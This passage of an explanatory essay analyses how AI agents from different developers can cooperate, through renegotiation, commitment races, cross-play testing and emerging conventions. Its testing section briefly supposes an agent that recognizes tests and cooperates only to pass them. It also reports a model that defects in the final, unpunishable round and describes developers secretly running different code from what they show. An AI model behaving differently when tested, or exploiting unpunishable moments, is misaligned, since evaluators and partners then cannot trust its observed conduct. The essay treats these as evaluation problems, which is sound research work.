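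4. Player 2 reasons in the same way and adds the outcomes from (1, 1) to (1, 3). The two additions have only (1, 1) in common, and the programs agree on it.

Player 1 stops there because of step 3. If player 1 also offered (2, 2), a player 2 who would have accepted (3, 1) could gain by refusing it. Player 1 might then lose the chance of getting 3.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that even if the programs renegotiate as many times as they like and improve on the result every time, they may end up barely above the minimum. This can happen if each player expects the other to give way almost entirely in the last round, and so concedes as little as possible until then. If each concedes 0.001 per round for ten rounds, they finish with 1.01 each, although an even lottery between Slots 1 and 2 would have given them 2 each.

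The term comes from Matthew Rabin, who showed in 1991 that players who talk before a game are guaranteed this minimum if they know each other's strategies, but not if they may be mistaken about them. Conditional programs extend the guarantee to players with mistaken beliefs.

In the original two-protocol game, player 1's lowest efficient payoff is 2 and player 2's is 1. These minimums are better for both players than the 1.33 and 0.67 they would get by randomizing. But the minimums depend on which protocols exist. Once someone publishes protocol C, the efficient outcomes extend to (5, 0), and player 2's minimum falls from 1 to 0. Banning protocols that give one side nothing would hardly help, because a protocol with payoffs of (4.9, 0.1) would lower player 2's minimum almost as far. Developers who rely on a minimum need to agree on which protocols to include when calculating it.

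### What the guarantee assumes

The theorem requires each player to be certain that partners won't punish a willingness to renegotiate. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a later plan for work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats whether this assumption is justified as an open question. The argument for it is that player 1 can offer the minimum only to partners who don't bargain harder because of the offer, so a partner who does bargain harder loses it. But a partner might not check whether the offer is conditional, and might demand more from any program that renegotiates at all. DiGiovanni also concedes that the published algorithm needs reworking, because it offers the minimum unconditionally and so invites exploitation.

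In the Scheduling Game, the prospect of renegotiation can tempt a player to insist on its preferred slot. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a 20 percent chance that player 2 will give way. Without renegotiation, insisting on Slot 1 earns 0.6 on average and giving way earns 1, so player 1 gives way. If renegotiation raises the payoff from a clash from 0 to 1, insisting earns 1.4 on average, so player 1 insists. A safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off than under the original strategies, but it can change which strategies players start from, much as insurance can lead people to take more risks (moral hazard).

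DiGiovanni considers two conditions that partners might impose to guard against this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands whether or not its partner takes part in the improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it makes the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the partner would not take part. An agent that demands 60 percent whether or not its partner takes part, but would have demanded only 50 percent if it had not expected the improvement, meets the first condition but fails the second. Researchers disagree about whether the second condition is necessary. It is also much harder to check, because the partner would have to know what the developer would have built in different circumstances.

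Renegotiation also requires each program to recognize the other's template. The developers can write their defaults however they like, but they must agree on the outer layer, including how a program states its acceptable sets. This is much less demanding than CliqueBot, which needs the entire text to match, but two firms that each invent their own renegotiation format will still get 0. Both programs must also reach the same conclusion about what the defaults would have done. If the defaults are language models that answer differently each time, the programs would need a shared record or shared random numbers to reach that conclusion.

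The conditional sets are harder still, because each program has to verify how the other would have responded to programs it never met. Surrogate goals may avoid this problem. A developer gives an agent a new goal that it cares about slightly more than its principal's real one, so that threats will target the new goal. The agent concedes as much as before, but the principal loses nothing that matters if a threat is carried out. DiGiovanni suggests that a partner might then need to verify only the change of goal, though whether this works is unresolved.

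Finally, the theorem shows only that players do no worse by taking part. The conclusion that they will take part depends on assuming that they choose the more accommodating program whenever they are indifferent. Players who would otherwise be indifferent will not build that program if doing so lowers their payoff at all. Suppose the feature lowers a developer's payoff by 0.05 per encounter, 30 percent of encounters end in a clash, and the feature raises the payoff from each clash from 0 to 1 when both sides have it. Building it is then worthwhile only if the chance that the partner also has it is above one in six, and the first developer to build it may have no such partner.

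### Committing first

So far, the developers have submitted their programs at the same time. A developer who moves first can skip the bargaining. If player 1 visibly and irrevocably commits to Slot 1, player 2's best reply is to accept it and get a payoff of 1.

This reasoning is dangerous because both sides can follow it. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about consequences will want to commit as early as possible, and that committing too soon can lead to disaster. The next table adds the choice to commit early or wait to the Scheduling Game, assuming that two players who both wait will agree on an even lottery between Slots 1 and 2.

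| | Player 2 commits | Player 2 waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player 1 commits | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Player 1 waits | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In the equilibrium where both players randomize, each commits half the time. They clash in a quarter of encounters, and each averages 1.5, less than the 2 each would get if both waited.

AIs that can read each other's code can still commit to incompatible demands if reading takes time. DiGiovanni describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of a resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before either finds out.

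Renegotiation can intensify the race to commit. If a clash gives the players (1, 1) instead of (0, 0), committing is never worse than waiting and usually better, so both players commit and each gets 1. The guarantee then lowers their average payoff from 1.5 to 1. For players who would have committed anyway, it raises the payoff from 0 to 1. Which effect is larger depends on how much the guarantee changes players' demands, so foreknowledge independence may matter in practice even if the theory doesn't require it.

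A waiting period is one possible remedy. Each side announces a commitment that becomes binding only after a delay, and either side can withdraw during the delay if it sees a conflict. The rules for the delay need care, because the sides may then compete over who withdraws last. Some people expect very capable AI systems to solve the problem themselves. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued this in April 2025, but its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to a narrower claim, that a solution could keep slightly excessive demands from escalating to disaster.

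### Where the regress can end

An agreed fallback is the least demanding way to end the regress, because the parties only have to agree on what happens if they can't settle what is fair. In the Scheduling Game, the fallback secures a payoff of 1 for each player, half of what an even lottery would give. A fallback can also narrow the remaining disagreement. If the players of the original two-protocol game adopt (2, 1) as their fallback instead of (0, 0), the egalitarian outcome moves from (2, 2) to (2.67, 1.67), while the Nash outcome stays at (3, 1.5) and the utilitarian outcome at (4, 1). The range of payoffs that these rules give player 1 shrinks by a third.

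*A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) extends this idea with a procedure for players who propose different rules. The procedure improves the fallback step by step until the result is efficient. It gets more out of the players' partial agreement than the Pareto meet minimum does, but both sides have to accept the procedure first.

The regress can also end in a choice in which no party has a stake, such as the selection function, the template or the programming language. The parties still have to make the same choice, but they can let either side decide or adopt whichever version came first. However, a choice that looks neutral may favour one side. For example, a template that lets a program list only ten acceptable outcomes could favour developers whose demands are simple.

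A focal point can do better than the fallback when the players' positions are symmetric. In the Scheduling Game, the even lottery between Slots 1 and 2 stands out and gives each player an expected payoff of 2. A fallback of 1 makes proposing this lottery less risky, because each player gets 1 instead of 0 if the proposal fails. However, it also makes insisting on Slot 1 less risky. In asymmetric games, several outcomes may seem equally obvious.

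Developers can avoid much of this by agreeing before they deploy their agents. They can talk for as long as they need, and a failed meeting delays them instead of causing a mismatch. They also may not yet know which side of the bargain their users will be on. A platform that sets the rules for other people's agents could also compare sets of rules without predicting how the agents will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) begins to formalize this problem.

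An early agreement doesn't need to cover the division of gains. A common template, a selection function and a fallback would be enough for renegotiation, and developers are less likely to fight over these than over A and B. Developers also need to avoid ruling the option out by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a company that, for safety reasons, forbids its AI to change its values without human approval. If the AI were then threatened when it could not reach anyone, it could not adopt a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for that one case, which a company could easily write in before deployment.

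## Testing agents against partners built by others

A developer who has chosen a protocol still needs to test whether it works with agents that other companies build. Tests against copies of the same agent can't show this, since even CliqueBot does perfectly with its own copies. The basic tool is a cross-play matrix, which shows how each agent in a group performs with every other agent.

### A small cross-play matrix

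Suppose three developers enter agents for the Prisoner's Dilemma: CliqueBot, PrudentBot with a threshold of 0.99, and the ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05. Each cell shows the row agent's average payoff.

| | CliqueBot | PrudentBot | ε-grounded FairBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1.15 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 3 | 1.15 |
| ε-grounded FairBot | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3 |

Every agent earns the full 3 with its own kind and about 1, the payoff from mutual defection, with the others. To compare results across games, a tester can rescale payoffs so that the fallback counts as 0 and the best achievable outcome as 1:

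score = (payoff − fallback) / (best outcome − fallback).

The three self-play cells then average 1.00 and the six cross-play cells average 0.02. Testers should report the two averages separately, because the average of all nine cells, 0.34, would make these agents look moderately compatible.

Adding FairBot to the group makes the matrix more useful. FairBot earns 1 with CliqueBot and 3 with each of the other two, so its cross-play score is 0.67. The developers of PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot can also spot the threshold problem from the low payoffs between their agents. Cross-play scores treat all partners as equally common. If 80 percent of FairBot's partners were CliqueBots, its average payoff would fall from 2.33 to 1.4.

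When the players have different roles, each pair needs two tests, with the roles swapped in the second. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) reports such tests. Scores varied substantially with both the partner and the task layout.

Developers should also keep some partners out of training. If they adjust an agent until it does well with every partner in the matrix, its scores there no longer show how it would do with unfamiliar ones. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports a similar problem with new situations in a contest for language-model agents. Several participants found that their agents had scored much higher on the scenarios available during development than in the final evaluation, which used 14 new ones.

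### What strangers can achieve

The best achievable outcome may be worse for strangers than for partners who trained together. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a game called Cat and Dog. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. They share a reward of 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal with no penalty by turning on a light or leaving it off, or she can take a penalty of 5 to remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal. Either player can also end the game, for a reward of 1 if Alice ends it and 0.5 if Bob does.

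Partners who have agreed that the light means "cat" score 10. Strangers have no reason to prefer this convention to the opposite one, so the best they can reliably do is remove the wall and score 5. An agent that does this has made no mistake, but it gets only half marks if 10 is the standard.

Averages can also hide failures. In another of the games, one pair of agents might earn a reward of 8 every time, while another earns 10 in 80 percent of games and nothing in the rest. Both average 8, but the first pair is more dependable, so Hayler and colleagues report failure rates alongside average rewards.

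### How models from five companies coordinate

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on nine small games in which both players always receive the same reward. In the prompts, they told the models that they would be scored with unfamiliar partners. Some models acted as text agents, which choose each move as it comes up. Others acted as code agents, which write a program for both roles in advance. Five models from different companies wrote six programs each. The table shows their average rewards in Cat and Dog.

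| Model | Program paired with itself | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |

With other companies' programs, all five models scored far below the 5 they could have gotten by removing the wall. The figures in the middle column are rough because they rest on only three pairs of programs per model, but they suggest that a developer can't solve the problem by testing separate runs of its own model. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did almost perfectly on that test but did worst with other companies' programs.

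The programs failed because they looked for a convention in the labels and found different ones. Many paired the first animal with the first signal but disagreed about which signal came first. Some put "on" first, so a lit bulb meant "cat", while others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, so an unlit bulb meant "cat". Even a rule to use alphabetical order would fail if one agent read the game in English and the other in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

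Labels sometimes worked as focal points. In a game called Tiny Hanabi Fixed, programs from different companies all matched letters to numbers in the same order and averaged 9.53 out of 10. The safe option would have given them 8.

More capable models don't reliably coordinate better. As text agents in Alice's role, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75 percent of trials, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only 6 to 11 percent, depending on how much reasoning it did. Claude Opus 5's rate rose from 0 at low reasoning effort to 74 percent at high effort. Upgrading a model or changing its settings can therefore alter an agent's compatibility, so a matrix should include several versions of each model.

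*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) also found no clear link between capability and cooperation. In a task for ten copies of the same model, o3 reached 17 percent of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50 percent.

Cross-play doesn't always fail, though. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams in Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their teammates. Teams of only Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Mixed teams scored in between, with no sign that the two models were incompatible. This was a single pairing of models, and the evidence is preliminary.

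### Coordination-friendly definitions

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers give their agents a shared set of general instructions, which they call a coordination-friendly definition (CFD). Their hand-written CFD tells the agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. The agent checks whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use, and whether two players in identical positions could swap the roles it has in mind. If either is true, it should choose another action.

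In Cat and Dog, the researchers paired four text agents (Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2) in all 16 combinations of roles. With the CFD, every pair removed the wall and earned 5 in every game, whereas without it the average reward for a pairing ranged from −1 to 7. Showing the models examples of good play in three other games helped much less.

The results for code agents were mixed. The next table shows average rewards when programs written by different models played each other. Ad-Hoc Conventions resembles Cat and Dog but lasts ten rounds, so partners can establish a convention during play. In the harder version, a hidden rule also scrambles Alice's signals before Bob sees them.

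| Game | Safe option | Without CFD | With CFD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat and Dog | 5 | −0.51 | 4.46 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 50 | 25.5 | 36.2 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, scrambled signals | 50 | 51.2 | 43.7 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 8 | 9.53 | 7.10 |

In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the CFD discouraged an arbitrary convention even though nearly all the programs shared it. It had a similar drawback for text agents in Ad-Hoc Conventions. Without the CFD, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 averaged 96 and 83 when each played with a copy of itself. With it, they got exactly 50 because they took the safe option in every round instead of building a convention. Hayler and colleagues consider this excess of caution better than relying on conventions that can fail badly, which is reasonable when a mismatch does serious harm.

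They also used an automated search to write a CFD. This CFD is about a third as long as the hand-written one and instructs agents to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have. It brought modest gains in play between different companies' models, although the search had used only programs written by Grok 4.1 Fast. Neither CFD improved text agents' scores in a small version of Hanabi.

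A CFD can help even if only one side uses it. In Cat and Dog, Alice earns 5 with any sensible Bob if she removes the wall. If Bob sees an unexplained signal, he can end the game for 0.5 instead of risking a loss of 10. But the players share a reward in all nine games, so the games don't show whether a CFD would help agents that prefer different protocols.

### Similar competence, different cooperation

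When interests conflict, models from different companies differ much more in how often they cooperate than in how well they compete. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven companies on 38 games, in 51,906 trials. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. An index of competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38, and scores in coordination games ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85.

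The models coordinated better here than in Cat and Dog, probably because most games lasted ten rounds and the players could adjust to each other.

The comparison between the two extremes is inexact, and part of the gap may come from the different opponents they faced. Sixteen mostly cheaper models, including GPT-5 Nano, played one another five times per pairing and game. Nine stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, once per game and strategy.

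Comparisons among the cheaper models are fairer, and they show large changes over time. Cooperation fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 percent with GPT-5 Mini, while among Google's models it rose from 8.3 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. Between the two OpenAI models, the defection rate roughly doubled, from about 50 to 94 percent, and a partner that relied on the agent's cooperation would certainly notice the change. Affonso mistakenly warns that a company making this upgrade would find that its agent defects 33 times as often.

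Overall cooperation rates can also hide when an agent stops cooperating. The prompts included the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in the last round. Testers should therefore include final rounds and other situations in which cheating goes unpunished.

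### Comparing repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

An agent's results also depend on the rules under which it meets its partners. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, kept six models and four social dilemmas fixed and varied only these rules. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played in every combination, including with their own copies. The researchers compared four kinds of rules:

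- Under repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80 percent after each round and see the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players change partners each round and see the new partner's recent history. A richer version adds the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- Under mediation, players can let a third party act for them according to a published plan, which can depend on who else has delegated.
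- Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed and voted on the plans or contracts. In the table, 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of a simulation in which models with higher payoffs gradually replace the others.

| Rules | Average score | After selection |
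| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Reputation, richer version | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theory doesn't predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the richer form of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that further rounds are likely enough in the mechanisms that depend on them. But mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the theorem can't be used to predict which one real models will reach. Under reputation, the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history.

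In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that models understand contracts and mediation more easily than a history, which needs interpretation, and that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for interpreting it. Tewolde cautions that the ranking applies to these particular versions. A reputation system with an explicit norm, for example, might do much better.

The high scores after selection show what could happen if users abandoned models that earn less. An agent deployed today will meet the unselected mixture, so the first column is the better guide for its developer.

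An average score also doesn't show how the gains are divided. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes too nice in this setting. A developer should therefore check its own users' payoffs as well as the average.

### Partners with other instructions, and partners not yet built

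Two companies can build very different agents on the same model by giving them different instructions. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested this with Kimi K2, which wrote programs for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and for the Coin Game. Some agents had instructions to maximize their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. Over ten stages, each agent could study its opponent's previous program and write a new one.

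Agents of every type did best against those that avoided deception, but exploited them only moderately. In simulations of long-run competition, the plain payoff maximizers took over in the Coin Game. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mixture. A matrix that varied only the model would miss such differences. Every agent in this experiment used the same model, so it couldn't show how results differ between models.

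In the same paper's test of how well models predict a program's behaviour, the models made significantly more errors with programs that randomize. The ε-grounded FairBot randomizes, so developers who use it should check that their partners can predict its behaviour correctly.

The Open-Strategy Dictator Game shows that removing one partner can change which strategy wins. In Glass's tournament of nine written strategies, "Mirror", which treats each player as that player would treat it, came first with 59.06 points. "Cooperation coalition", which takes everything from players who always share, came second with 59.01. Without "Chivalry", the only conditional cooperator that punishes the coalition, the coalition wins with 54.9 points to Mirror's 52.2.

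No test can include every possible partner, so testers should include the designs other developers are likely to build and repeat the test when new designs appear.

If a language model interprets the strategies, its judgment is part of the test. Glass had three models judge all 81 combinations of dictator and recipient. Any two of them agreed on 94 to 98 percent of the decisions and disagreed only on borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counts as helping exploiters.

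### Rare failures

A clean test record is weak evidence about failures that are rare but serious. If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, and this approximation is too rough for very small samples. The CFD test in Cat and Dog used five games per pairing. Five successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 45 percent for that pairing, though the 80 successes across all pairings are much stronger evidence.

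Suppose an agent gains 2 per deal from cooperating but loses 1,000 from a failure. The agent is worth using only if it fails less than once in 500 deals, and establishing this would take about 1,500 tests without a failure. If partners differ, the tester needs that many tests with each one. Creating high-stakes situations is more efficient than waiting for them to arise by chance, but testers must then guess which situations are dangerous.

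The severity of failures matters as well as their frequency. In Brittle Bridge, another of Hayler and colleagues' games, two agents lose 1,000 if they stand on a bridge together for too long. When Grok 4.1 Fast played with a copy of itself, the CFD raised the failure rate from 14 to 30 percent but improved the average result from −150 to −16. The agents sometimes got stuck waiting for each other with the CFD, but this led to much smaller losses than the bridge collapses that sometimes happened without it.

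### Agents that behave differently when tested

An agent's behaviour can also depend on the test prompt. GPT-5.2 removed the wall in Cat and Dog about 75 percent of the time, but only about 5 percent of the time when the prompt said that its partner was an identical copy. Renaming the signals or translating the game into German also changed several models' choices, although the payoffs stayed the same. Tests should therefore use the same prompts, tools and information about partners that the agent will have in deployment.

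This won't stop an agent that recognizes a test and cooperates only to pass it. A developer could build such an agent deliberately, or training that rewards good test results could produce one. Testers can make tests harder to recognize by hiding them among ordinary deals, and they can compare test results with records from deployment. None of the studies above made that comparison, so they don't show how far good test results carry over to deployment.

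### Whether the inspected agent is the one that runs

FairBot and similar programs protect their users only if the code they read is the code that runs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner assume this and acknowledge that real agents may reveal less. Glass's game ensures it by design, because the judge carries out the published documents. Real developers could show one program and run another, and Duclaux and colleagues showed that this defeats the purpose of reading code if nobody can detect it.

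An imperfect check can still deter cheating. Suppose a developer shows FairBot to a partner that uses FairBot, but secretly runs DefectBot. The developer earns 4 instead of 3 if nobody notices. If a check before the game catches the swap with probability *q*, and the partner then defects, the developer earns 4 − 3*q* on average, so swapping stops being worthwhile once *q* exceeds one third. A check that comes only after the game needs a penalty to deter swapping. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

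For a short program, the simplest check is to compare the hash of the code the partner has inspected with the hash of the code that is running. A hash is a value calculated from a file's contents, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The partner can't simply trust the other developer to report the second hash honestly. Some processors can sign a statement of which software they have loaded, which is called remote attestation. The partner then has to trust the processor's maker instead of the other developer.

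Language-model agents are harder to verify because their behaviour also depends on the model's weights, the prompt, the tools and the settings. If a program sends questions to a model on another company's servers, the program's hash stays the same when that company updates the model. Affonso's results suggest that such an update could turn a cooperative agent into one that almost always defects. The hashes would have to cover everything that affects the agent's decisions, and the parties would have to recheck them after each update.

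Another solution is for both developers to submit their programs to a third party, which gives each program the other's code, runs both, and acts on their outputs. Mediation in CoopEval is similar because the mediator itself acts on the published plan. The developers must trust the third party, but they no longer have to verify each other's computers. This approach is better suited to small programs that make one important decision than to large agents that work with confidential data.

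Agents may also need explicit instructions to demand such evidence. In experiments that Tewolde describes, language models generally cooperated more when told that their partner made similar decisions. It made little difference whether the similarity score came from a meaningful evaluation or was arbitrary.

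## Fixing the standard before deployment or letting conventions emerge

Companies whose agents fail to cooperate in tests can agree on a shared protocol before deployment, or they can deploy first and let agents and later developers adapt to what others do. In *A Myopic (and Sometimes Blind) Eye on the Main Chance*, Shalizi places institutions on a spectrum from policy, which people create deliberately, to custom, which is a side effect of their habits. A protocol standard can lie anywhere on this spectrum.

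### The case for agreeing first

Agents can learn a shared protocol only if failures during learning are tolerable. A mismatch or two hardly matters in a long game, but two agents that meet only once and choose between A and B at random fail half the time and never get a second try. Clifton's case for coordination by the principals is strongest here, because agents can't safely learn by trial and error when a first encounter could escalate into serious conflict.

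Groups that learn separately may also settle on different conventions, which can be expensive to change later. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) gives the example of New South Wales and Victoria, two Australian states that had different rail gauges. Until late in the twentieth century, every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch from one gauge to the other.

Something similar may be starting with AI agents. Albayaydh and Zhao report that more than 150 organizations have adopted Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which doesn't cover the quality of the bargains agents reach. They warn that whatever agents happen to do may become standard practice by default. Developers also find it harder to agree on a standard as they learn which side of a deal their users will usually be on.

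*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) shows what a rule set before deployment can achieve. It considers a building with about 100 mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. A single programmer could plan all the robots' movements, but would have to redo the work whenever a robot joined or left. The robots could instead negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but they might then have to negotiate at every step. A rule such as "keep to the right" prevents all head-on collisions without negotiation, and each programmer can still decide where their robot goes.

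### The case for waiting

The same paper also shows how wasteful an early rule can be. If the robots cannot detect each other, Shoham and Tennenholtz's rule sends them all along one fixed loop through every point of a square grid. They never collide, but on a 100-by-100 grid, a robot needs 9,999 steps to reach the point just behind it. If the robots can detect others one step away, a more flexible rule lets them take nearly the shortest route. Had a designer made the first rule permanent, robots with better sensors would still have to follow the loop. A cooperation standard written for agents that can't verify each other's code could similarly become outdated once they can.

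Designers may also have to choose before the options exist. In *On the emergence of social conventions* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1997), factory robots must choose between two kinds of connector that came out two years after the robots were designed. Either kind works, but robots that choose different kinds have to pay for a conversion. The designer could have given the robots a rule for learning from experience, but not a rule about which connector to use.

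Finally, developers may have no reason to follow a rule somebody else designed. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that the theory of social laws assumes that agents obey, although obeying may be irrational when each agent has a different designer. This is less of a problem for a convention that arose through use, because agents adopted it for their own benefit.

### How conventions arise without a designer

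*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) describes how a population can reach a convention even if its members know little and are only slightly rational. In Young's model, called adaptive play, players drawn from a large population usually choose the best response to a sample of what others did recently, but occasionally they make a mistake or try something else.

In a simplified version, developers deploy one after another. Each looks at the ten most recent choices, then submits FairBot or DefectBot. Building FairBot lowers a developer's payoff by 0.5, so FairBot is the better choice if more than a quarter of partners use it. Each developer picks the worse program by mistake 1 percent of the time.

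1. Everyone starts with DefectBot. When one developer submits FairBot by mistake, the next sees one FairBot among ten programs and submits DefectBot.
2. Eventually, three of the last ten choices happen to be FairBot. It is now the better choice, so the next developer submits it on purpose, and later developers do the same.
3. To return to DefectBot, developers would have to submit it by mistake eight times in ten choices.

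Developers take about 30,000 decisions on average to switch to FairBot and about 280 trillion to switch back, so over a long enough period they use FairBot almost all the time. The switching time depends heavily on how often they make mistakes. At an error rate of 5 percent, the switch to FairBot takes only a few hundred decisions.

Young calls a convention stochastically stable if the population spends a substantial share of its time there in the long run, even as mistakes become extremely rare. According to *The Evolution of Conventions*, stochastically stable conventions are essentially the risk-dominant equilibria in two-by-two games, but the two can differ in larger games. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, likewise found that continual random changes drastically reduce the set of equilibria that last.

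The convention that lasts may not be the best one. If using FairBot reduces an agent's payoff by 1.5, three mistakes are enough to switch the population from FairBot to DefectBot, but switching it back takes eight. DefectBot therefore prevails in the long run, even though everyone would earn 1.5 if they all used FairBot and only 1 if they all used DefectBot.

### Which conventions last when interests conflict

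Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, applies a similar model to rules that favour different groups. In one example, husbands and wives must agree on who owns their property. Sole ownership is worth 5 to the owner and 1 to the other spouse, joint ownership is worth 3 to each, and disagreement is worth nothing. Joint ownership prevails in the long run because unequal rules are easier to dislodge. The group that gets 1 has little to lose, so a few deviations by the other group are enough to make it try something else.

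In the two-protocol game, the same calculation gives a tie, as risk dominance did. If player 1s and player 2s come from separate populations, dislodging either protocol takes deviations by just over a third of one population.

A compromise protocol that alternates between A and B, for average payoffs of (3, 1.5), would break the tie. Once everyone uses it, more than three sevenths (about 43 percent) of one population would have to deviate before the other population followed. The compromise therefore prevails in the long run, which gives developers a reason to publish one even if nobody adopts it at first.

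These predictions are of little use for judging which convention will be in place next year, since the technology may be replaced before the long-run outcome is reached. They also depend on mistakes being about equally likely under every convention. Economists have since shown that if the chance of a mistake can vary with the current convention, any stable convention can be the one that lasts, given suitable mistake rates.

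### Rules that agents learn in use

Agents can reach a convention much faster if they are still learning and no convention exists yet. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997) study a rule called Highest Cumulative Reward, under which an agent switches to another action if that action has recently earned it more in total than its current one. They prove that agents following this rule eventually agree on a convention in a simple coordination game.

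They also prove that no rule of this type can guarantee a convention among *n* agents in fewer than roughly *n* log *n* meetings, because every agent that starts with the wrong action has to take part in at least one. If 100 agents meet in random pairs, it takes about 260 meetings on average before everyone has taken part. Going from 100 agents to 10,000 only doubles the number of meetings each agent needs.

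In simulations with 100 agents and two options, more than 85 percent of the agents agreed on one option within 800 meetings in 3,010 of 4,000 trials. When agents forgot their history each time they switched options, the number of successful trials rose to 3,298. Forgetting helps because old experience comes from a time when other agents behaved differently. Extra options did limited harm, since halving the number of successful trials took more than four times as many options.

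Learning to cooperate was much harder. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule worked so slowly that Shoham and Tennenholtz consider it useless for most practical purposes. Their guarantee that cooperation eventually emerges also holds only if mutual defection counts as a loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, mutual defection gives each agent a payoff of 1, so agents that all started by defecting would see only gains and never try anything else. Developers can therefore rely on learning more confidently for choosing between equally good formats than for getting agents to cooperate at all.

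### Conventions among language models

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) tested whether groups of language models form conventions on their own. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each agent gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The agents saw only their own last five interactions and didn't know that they belonged to a larger group.

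Each group consisted of 24 copies of one model: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The groups came to agree on a letter with every model, by round 15 for three of them and later for Llama 2, the least advanced. Agreement also emerged in groups of up to 200 agents, in about the same number of rounds, and when all 26 letters were available.

Groups settled on some letters much more often than others, and the favourites varied between models. Individual preferences may explain some of this, since agents choosing from the whole alphabet overwhelmingly picked A from the start. But groups also developed a collective bias when individual agents had none. Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8 percent of the time in their first interaction and 48.7 percent in their second, neither significantly different from an even split, but 56.3 percent in their third.

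The difference came from how agents reacted to their history. An agent that had failed to match twice, playing M and then Q, returned to M 85 percent of the time. After failing with Q and then M, it returned to Q only 45 percent of the time. Such differences add up as agents respond to one another. Testing one agent alone would not reveal them, so a developer can't use such a test to predict which convention a group will reach.

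Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a group could lose its convention. They let the group settle on one letter, then added committed agents that always used the other. In an earlier experiment with people, about 25 percent of the group had to be committed before the rest followed. With language models, the share ranged from 2 percent for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent for Llama 2, and it also depended on which letter the group had started with. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents.

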